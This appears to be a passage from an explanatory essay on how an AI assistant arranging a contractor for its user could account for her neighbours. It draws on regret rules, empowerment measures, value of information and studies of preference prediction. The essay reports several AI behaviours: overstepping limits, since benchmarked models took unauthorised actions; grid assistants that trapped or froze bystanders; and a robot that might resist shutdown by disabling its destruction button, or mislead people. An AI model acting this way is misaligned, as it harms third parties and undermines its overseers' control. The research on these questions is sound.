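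*Minimax regret* also does without probabilities, but is less drastic than the worst-case rule. The regret of an action is how much better the best alternative would have turned out, and the rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 70 points for 7 a.m., if everyone minds badly, and 25 for 11 a.m., if nobody does, so this rule also picks 11 a.m. If the early slot were worth 60 points to Mara, the largest regrets would be 40 for 7 a.m. and 55 for 11 a.m., so the rule would pick 7 a.m., while the worst-case rule would still pick 11 a.m. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports that minimax-regret plans did much better than worst-case plans when a program had only partial knowledge of the rewards. However, the comparison measured regret under the true rewards, which favours the regret rule.

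Counting only losses can block changes that most people would welcome. Suppose the landlord lets Mara choose brighter lights for the hallway, and each neighbour has an 80% chance of gaining 3 points and a 20% chance of losing 10 because light shines under their door. Each neighbour gains 0.4 points on average. But an assistant that counts only losses calculates a weighted loss of 10 and refuses unless the lights are worth more than 10 points to Mara.

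The result also depends on the starting state. If building works have woken the neighbours at seven all week, another early drill takes little away from them, so the losses-only rule allows it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that a learner could still cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it. Mara's assistant could book 7 a.m. and send each neighbour chocolates, but this would compensate them fairly only if the assistant had correctly guessed how much they value their sleep.

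Another of their rules depends only on the agent with the lowest expected return. In Mara's building every neighbour has the same expected loss of 4.8 points, or 2.4 after weighting, so this rule gives 7 a.m., as it would in a building of a hundred flats.

In many cases, the exact weight a learner gives another agent hardly matters. In one test, two agents needed the same key, and a learner with no concern for the other agent left with it. Returning the key lost the learner 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 was enough to make the learner return it. But very large weights can cause harm. In another example, a learner that weighted a gardener's interests ten times as heavily as its own built a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

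### Penalties for side effects

Some designers avoid value functions for other people by penalising the agent for changing its surroundings. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues summarise this work, the agent's reward becomes

$$r - \beta\, d(s, s_{\text{base}}),$$

where *d* measures how far the present state *s* is from a baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The number *β* sets the size of the penalty. One choice of *d*, *relative reachability*, is the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach other states. A similar method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which the designers can pick at random.

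Both methods discourage an agent from breaking a vase, since it could never return to a state with the vase intact. But they measure only what the agent can still do. The hole in Mara's wall and everything the assistant can do afterwards will be the same whether the contractor drills at 7 or 11, so the penalty would be equal for both times.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a stricter rule. An agent may change only the features of the world that its user has said it may change. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. If the robot has permission for none of these changes, the job can become slow or impossible. Similarly, Mara's contractor could never start if the assistant first had to be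 sure that no neighbour would mind the hour.

Their robot can therefore ask the user only about features that it would change if allowed. One box and one door aren't on any route it would choose, so it never asks about them. If it can ask about only a few features, it chooses them by minimax regret. This works because the user can give permission for her own carpet, but Mara can't give permission on behalf of her neighbours.

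### Protecting a person's control

An assistant could instead protect a person's empowerment, their influence over what happens next. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005 as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about its future state. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a version based on the actions the agent actually takes:

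$$E = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s).$$

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the agent's next *H* actions, and *S*ₕ is the state after them. The function *I*, called mutual information, measures in bits how much an observer learns about that later state from knowing the actions. If a man picks at random between four doors that lead to four different rooms, his empowerment is 2 bits. If somebody locks all four doors, it is 0, because he stays in the same place whatever he tries. Both values can be calculated without knowing which room he wants.

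Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers a bystander if

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}) > 0,$$

where *J* is the bystander's empowerment added up over a whole run, with later steps counting slightly less. The reference assistant acts at random. In their 2026 version, they generated 400 random layouts on a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each tried to reach goals, and an assistant could help the user by moving boxes. They trained one kind of assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Neither training objective included the bystander.

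| What the assistant could do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, trained on user's empowerment | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The other kind of assistant assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's future control, so it had less to gain from freezing.

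We can't infer from these rates how often an assistant would disempower somebody in ordinary life. The grids were tiny and the layout generator started the user boxed in, so conflict over space was likely. Small losses of empowerment also count the same as large ones. Comparing the columns is more informative, because they used the same layouts and differed only in the training objective.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights, using 110 other layouts in which agents had to pick up a key before reaching their goals. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward and the bystander significantly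 more. An assistant using this objective would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder with ten neighbours.

Empowerment suits some of the decisions Mara's assistant makes. If the contractor's van could park either on the street or across the garage exit, the assistant could tell that blocking the exit would take away people's choices without knowing where any of them were going. Empowerment is much less useful for decisions about noise. A sleeping neighbour has almost no influence over where he will be in the next hour, and waking him would increase it, so an assistant that tried to maximise the neighbours' empowerment over that hour would have a reason to choose the 7 a.m. drill.

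### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure control by the goals a person could achieve. A goal is any set of outcomes that someone might want, and the AI system doesn't try to work out which goals a person actually has. A person's power, in bits, is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta},$$

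where *V*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if they tried. The exponent *ζ*, which they usually set to 2, gives more credit for reliable outcomes. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) combines several people's power by scoring each person as −2 to the power −*ξW*, where *W* is that person's power in bits, and adding up the scores. Gains then count for less the more power someone already has. With *ξ* = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least that much choice. The paper also extends this to more people. For example, *ξ* has to be at least log₂ 11,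 or about 3.5, to protect one person's last choice against any gains to ten others who start with 1 bit each.

The 2025 paper includes a small test in which a locked door kept a person from reaching their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without estimating where the person wanted to go. The test had no bystander. Heitzig and Potham also list unwanted behaviour that this objective could produce. The robot might disable a button that would destroy it, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone, or mislead people about one another if that helped them reach more goals.

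Under this definition, "still asleep at half past seven" can be one of a neighbour's goals, so waking him reduces his power. But if he can choose with certainty among 1,000 goals, losing one reduces it by only log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits, because the measure weights sleep the same as any other outcome on the list. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could replace the plain sum over goals with an average that reflects its changing beliefs about which goals people have. That would fix the problem but also bring back the prior over preferences that the method was supposed to avoid.

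*Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that a system act on its estimate of a person's preferences when it is confident, and give more priority to keeping the person's options open as its confidence falls. This is sensible when an action could shut people out of something, but it doesn't help with a neighbour who wants quiet and has no use for more options.

People may not always want more control, even over their own affairs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This could mean that short-term ratings are a poor guide to people's interests, or that people sometimes want to hand over a decision. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly allows for this, because it accounts for people choosing less reliably when they have many options. Their robot would offer roughly (*e*^*β*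 − 1)/(*ζ* − 1) options, where *β* is how reliably the person picks the option they want. If *β* and *ζ* are both 2, it would offer about six.

### When a question is worth asking

The assistant could also ask the neighbours, if Mara agrees. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a standard formula for deciding when a question is worthwhile:

$$\text{net value of a question} = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c.$$

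*V*(*b*) is the value of the best action given the assistant's present beliefs *b*. Each *y* is a possible answer, *b*ᵧ is what the assistant would believe after hearing it, and *c* is the cost of asking. The assistant asks only if the average of *V*(*b*ᵧ) over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, exceeds *V*(*b*) by more than *c*. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

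For Mara's booking, this is the calculation that valued perfect knowledge of all ten neighbours at about 2.7 points, the difference between an average of 8.66 with their answers and 6 without. It rests on the probability that exactly *k* of the ten mind badly, which at the survey's 20% is

$$\binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k}.$$

Asking burdens the neighbours, who have to read and answer a note. If that burden is 0.2 points for each neighbour, the weighted total is 1 and the assistant should ask. If it is 0.6 points each, the weighted total is 3 and the assistant shouldn't ask. Mara's own time also counts, at full weight.

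Asking fewer people takes less effort, but the answers are less useful. A perfect answer from one neighbour is worth about 0.3 points, because it changes the booking only if he minds a lot. Answers from five neighbours are worth about 1.5 points.

Asking is most valuable when the decision is close. If the early slot were worth 24 points to Mara, the two bookings would be tied and ten perfect answers would be worth about 4.6 points. If the slot were worth 60, the same answers would be worth about 0.02, because the assistant would almost certainly book 7 a.m. anyway. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would treat both cases the same, since the assistant is equally unsure about the neighbours in each. Dong and colleagues compared their method with confidence thresholds of this kind in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method matched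 or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Timing also affects how much harm a question does. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research showing that interruptions do more damage at some moments than at others. If the assistant had somebody ring a night worker's doorbell at two in the afternoon to ask a question meant to protect his sleep, the doorbell would wake him. A note would let him read the question after he gets up.

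Current assistants often act when they should ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs the model took an action the user hadn't authorised, and in 7.6% such an action reached people outside the workspace. In one task, the model was asked to move a meeting and could overstep by sending new invitations to external partners. Other requests were ambiguous, such as forwarding an email when two fitted the description. The models were instructed to ask in such cases, but 38.8% of the time they acted without asking. The benchmark doesn't measure harm, and some of the unauthorised actions may have been welcome. Newer models may also do better. Still, a good rule for when to ask is of little use if the assistant doesn't notice that there is something to ask about.

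### Actions that someone can still correct

Asking is less useful when a mistake is easy to fix. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and hearing a correction afterwards. When users could easily correct its answers, the assistant often calculated that a question would add nothing. In a household planning test where it couldn't rely on corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%.

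Mara can correct a wrong booking with one message the night before. A neighbour finds out when the drill wakes him at 7 a.m., and complaining then can only limit the damage. The assistant should therefore rely less on bystanders than on its user to correct its mistakes.

The assistant can give the neighbours a chance to correct its estimate before the drilling starts. With Mara's agreement, it could book 7 a.m. with a contractor who allows free changes until the evening before, and put up a notice asking anyone who would mind badly to reply. If everybody who minds badly replies, the assistant learns as much as it would from questioning all ten neighbours, but on average only two people need to answer. If three replied, it would move the drilling to 11 a.m.

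Some people will miss the notice. If only half of those who mind badly reply, each silent neighbour still has about an 11% chance of minding badly. Two replies are then enough to justify the move, because the weighted loss rises to about 32. The notice is worth about 1.4 points instead of 2.7. An assistant that waited for a third reply would treat silence as consent from people who may never have seen the notice.

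The notice also depends on honest answers. A neighbour who would hardly mind the drill loses nothing by objecting, and if several people do that, Mara gives up her early slot to spare them very little disturbance. The assistant could ask for reasons, but these would often reveal facts, such as an illness or a night job, that it would be better not to hold.

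## Testing the estimates against real people

The rules for choosing an action take the assistant's estimates as given. A developer can check those estimates by asking people what they want and comparing their answers with the assistant's predictions. Medicine has the longest record of such tests, because doctors often have to work out what an unconscious patient would choose.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

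When a patient can't communicate and has left no clear instructions, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, a relative or other person who should make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers test how well surrogates do this while the patient can still answer. They describe an illness, ask the patient which treatments he would want, and ask the surrogate to predict his answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma from which he is unlikely to wake, and they ask whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stops.

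*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 such studies. Together the studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those the law would have assigned. Talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either, although the evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were markedly more accurate.

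One likely reason for the errors is that surrogates start from their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. Participants expected their partners to decide much as they themselves would.

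*Perspective Mistaking* (Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view helps people judge that person more accurately. The researchers told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective, then had them judge things like whether a smile was genuine or which activities their spouse would enjoy. The instruction didn't consistently improve accuracy, though most people expected it to. If anything, accuracy fell a little, and confidence sometimes rose. Participants did rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In a final experiment, talking to the other person did improve the predictions.

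A developer might likewise prompt an assistant to imagine being Mara's neighbour. The experiments were on people, so they don't show how the prompt would affect a language model, but they are a good reason to test the prompt before relying on it.

### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues also wrote a rule that uses no personal knowledge of the patient. Surveys show that most Americans wouldn't want life-saving treatment if it left them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. The rule therefore predicts that a patient wants treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and refuses it otherwise. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

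The rule gives everybody in a scenario the same answer, so its accuracy is the share of patients who gave that answer. It still did as well as the surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades. The comparison left out scenarios the surveys didn't cover. These were probably harder, which would explain why the surrogates scored 78% in the comparison and 68% overall. We can't tell whether the rule would match the surrogates on those scenarios.

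More recent predictors use facts about the individual. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained three models on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. The models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal preferences. The best model's accuracy averaged 70.6% on people left out of the training.

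All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. The Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* reports that the partners were right about 58% of the time and that a fair number said they didn't know. The hosts also say that basic facts such as age and sex predicted the answers better than personal values did.

The partners' accuracy is an easy standard to beat, however. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, a separate analysis of the Swiss survey, reports that 65.2% of 1,469 respondents wanted resuscitation. If Starke and colleagues' sample was similar, answering "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, only about five percentage points below the best model. It would also have been wrong about everyone who wanted to refuse.

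#### Language models as predictors

Some ethicists object that predictions from group data ignore a patient's own reasons, and personalised predictors are meant to address this objection. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal to fine-tune a language model on a patient's own emails, medical records and other writing. Critics worry that when this material doesn't cover a question, the model will default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and that experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

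Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that such a model could help even if it worked. If the patient wrote something relevant, the family and doctors should read it themselves, along with its date and context. If he didn't, the model will still produce an answer, possibly in his style, and nobody will be able to tell it is a guess. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that retrieves the patient's actual statements. This seems right when there is one clear statement, such as the note on the door opposite Mara's. It is less convincing when the evidence is spread over hundreds of small choices, none of which would mean much to a reader.

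Learning a person's preferences from their small choices takes a fair number of examples. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 sample answers from 50 synthetic patients, built from real cancer patients' responses, and had it predict further choices between two treatments. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time with five sample answers, 64% with ten and about 70% with 28. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), 20 examples of each person's moral choices hardly improved language models' predictions, but a small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time. Newer language models may make better use of examples, but a bystander usually provides none.

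Hospitals don't use these predictors, despite two decades of proposals. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) blame the design. They argue that the predictors imitate a written advance directive, giving a few general preferences regardless of the setting or how quickly the decision must be made.

Patients seem fairly open to preference predictors. In the survey that Sharadin cites, only 15.2% of the 1,169 respondents didn't want one used for them. Relatives who have made decisions for patients are more guarded, as the title *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors: Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used* shows. A neighbour might be even less open, since the prediction would be used to make a booking for somebody else.

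### Why no predictor can reach 100%

People don't always give the same answer twice. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* followed 104 patients who had chosen between life-prolonging care and comfort care. After a month, 81% gave the same answer, and 68% never changed it over one to three months of follow-up. Among the frail older people in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, only 61% were consistent over 24 weeks about whether extending life was important. At least 80% were consistent about each of the other five preferences, such as being comfortable.

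This inconsistency limits every predictor. Suppose a yes-or-no question has an answer that each person really holds, and people give that answer with probability *a* and slip with probability 1 − *a*. If slips on two occasions are independent, the two answers agree when the person slips both times or neither time. For an agreement rate of 75%,

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.75, \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.75)-1}}{2} \approx 0.85.$$

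A predictor that knew everyone's real answer would therefore match a given answer about 85% of the time. It would match about 72% of the time with 60% agreement, and about 89% with 80% agreement.

The ceiling is lower if some people are less consistent than others. Suppose half the participants always answer consistently and the other half answer at random. Agreement between the two interviews is still 75%, but the best possible predictor is right only 75% of the time. If people changed their minds between the interviews, the ceiling is higher, because their answers were more reliable within each interview than the agreement rate suggests.

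If the Swiss question had 75% agreement, the ceiling would be 85%, and the best model, at 70.6%, would have covered about a quarter of the distance to it from the majority answer's 65%. The model could then improve by at most about 15 points, rather than the 29 points between its score and 100%.

Some published scores are already adjusted for the ceiling set by people's own consistency, which makes them easy to misread. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) in which language models, given interviews with real people, predicted their answers with about 85% accuracy. That figure is a ratio. The models matched about 69% of people's survey answers, the people themselves matched about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, and 69 divided by 81 is 0.85. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore,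 reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It doesn't give the number of participants, how consistent they were, or how often guessing the most common answer would have matched theirs, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

### A test for Mara's assistant

A developer could recruit ten residents from each of 50 buildings, choosing people who don't use the assistant or appear in its users' files. For each building, the assistant would get only what it normally has, such as an address and perhaps a photo of the hallway. It would record its estimates before anyone surveyed the residents. People in one building tend to resemble each other, so the 500 residents would supply less information than 500 people chosen independently. If the correlation between neighbours' answers is 0.1, they would supply about as much as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 263, independently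 chosen people.

The questions should measure whether people mind and how much. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, planned a survey of this kind for patients, with 10 to 20 scenarios. Each would describe how burdensome a treatment is, its possible outcomes, and how likely and long-lasting each would be. Respondents would say whether they wanted the treatment and how strongly. A question about drilling could similarly give the hour and the length of the job, and include a recording of the noise through a wall. Residents could then name the smallest payment they would accept to put up with it, although the amount would also depend on how much money they have.

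It also matters whether people know what they are choosing. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who knew were about 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation. A predictor trained on such answers will learn people's misunderstandings along with their wishes.

The developer should ask the residents the same questions again two weeks later, to estimate the highest accuracy an assistant could be expected to reach. The minimum to beat is the accuracy of always guessing the majority answer. If 80% of residents hardly mind early drilling, an assistant that assumes nobody minds will be right about 80% of them. The comparison should also include the housing agency's survey figure and a simple statistical model, since simple models have often beaten language models at predicting individuals. Mara's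 guesses about her neighbours would make a useful human comparison.

#### Probabilities and strengths

An assistant that gives probabilities needs a check on its *calibration*. Of the people it gives a 20% chance of minding a lot, about one in five should turn out to mind a lot. The check needs many people because, as in a survey, chance can distort the result from a small sample.

Calibration isn't enough, because an assistant could give everyone the correct average without telling people apart. The *Brier score* measures both calibration and how well the assistant distinguishes between them. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person minds badly and 0 if not, so lower is better. If 20% of residents mind badly, predicting 0% for everyone scores 0.20 and predicting 20% for everyone scores 0.16. An assistant that correctly sorted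 the residents into halves with chances of 10% and 30% would score 0.15.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* fits a line relating people's real answers to the predicted ones and tests whether the slope is 1. The same check would work here for predicted strengths. If the assistant predicts that one resident will lose five points more than another, and the real difference averages one point, the slope is 0.2 and the assistant is exaggerating the differences between people.

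#### Errors for different groups

A good average can hide poor results for a small group. If the assistant is right about 72% of 900 residents and 50% of the other 100, its overall score is still about 70%. The developer should recruit extra people from small groups, because a score based on 100 people could be off by ten points either way.

The direction of the errors also matters. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation. A predictor could be equally accurate for two groups and still err toward withholding wanted treatment from one and forcing unwanted treatment on the other. The developer should also score predictions separately for people who disagree with the majority, to see whether the model falls back on the common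 view, as Earp and colleagues' critics fear.

#### The harm done by wrong decisions

The last score is for the bookings themselves. Suppose the early slot is worth 20 points to Mara instead of 30, and each of her ten neighbours independently has a 20% chance of minding badly. Three assistants would do as follows, averaged over many such buildings:

| What the assistant assumes | Neighbours it classifies correctly | Booking | Average result in points |
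|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody minds badly | 80% | 7 a.m. | −4 |
| Each neighbour has a 20% chance of minding badly | 80% | 11 a.m. | 0 |
| It knows exactly who minds badly | 100% | Whichever is better for that building | 3.1 |

The assistants in the top two rows have the same hit rate because both would predict that each neighbour hardly minds. But only the first does harm on average.

The developer should take the bookings from ordinary tasks whose instructions don't mention the neighbours, because an assistant may estimate the neighbours' preferences well when asked but never consider them when arranging a contractor.

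### What the test can't show

People's answers to a questionnaire may differ from how they react when the drill starts. Medical researchers have a harder problem because, as Earp and colleagues point out, an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction. Even a patient who recovers may no longer want what he wanted before. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) adds that survivors judge their treatment with hindsight. Mara's neighbours are easier to study, since a developer could ask them the day after a real job how much it bothered them. Their answers would still leave out anyone who had moved out or refused to talk.

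Residents' answers cannot settle the welfare weight, or how the neighbours' points compare with Mara's. The test could also miss rare, severe harms. If one person in a thousand depends on a breathing machine at home, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of including no such person. An assistant could then get a perfect score and still book the power cut that endangers someone who does.
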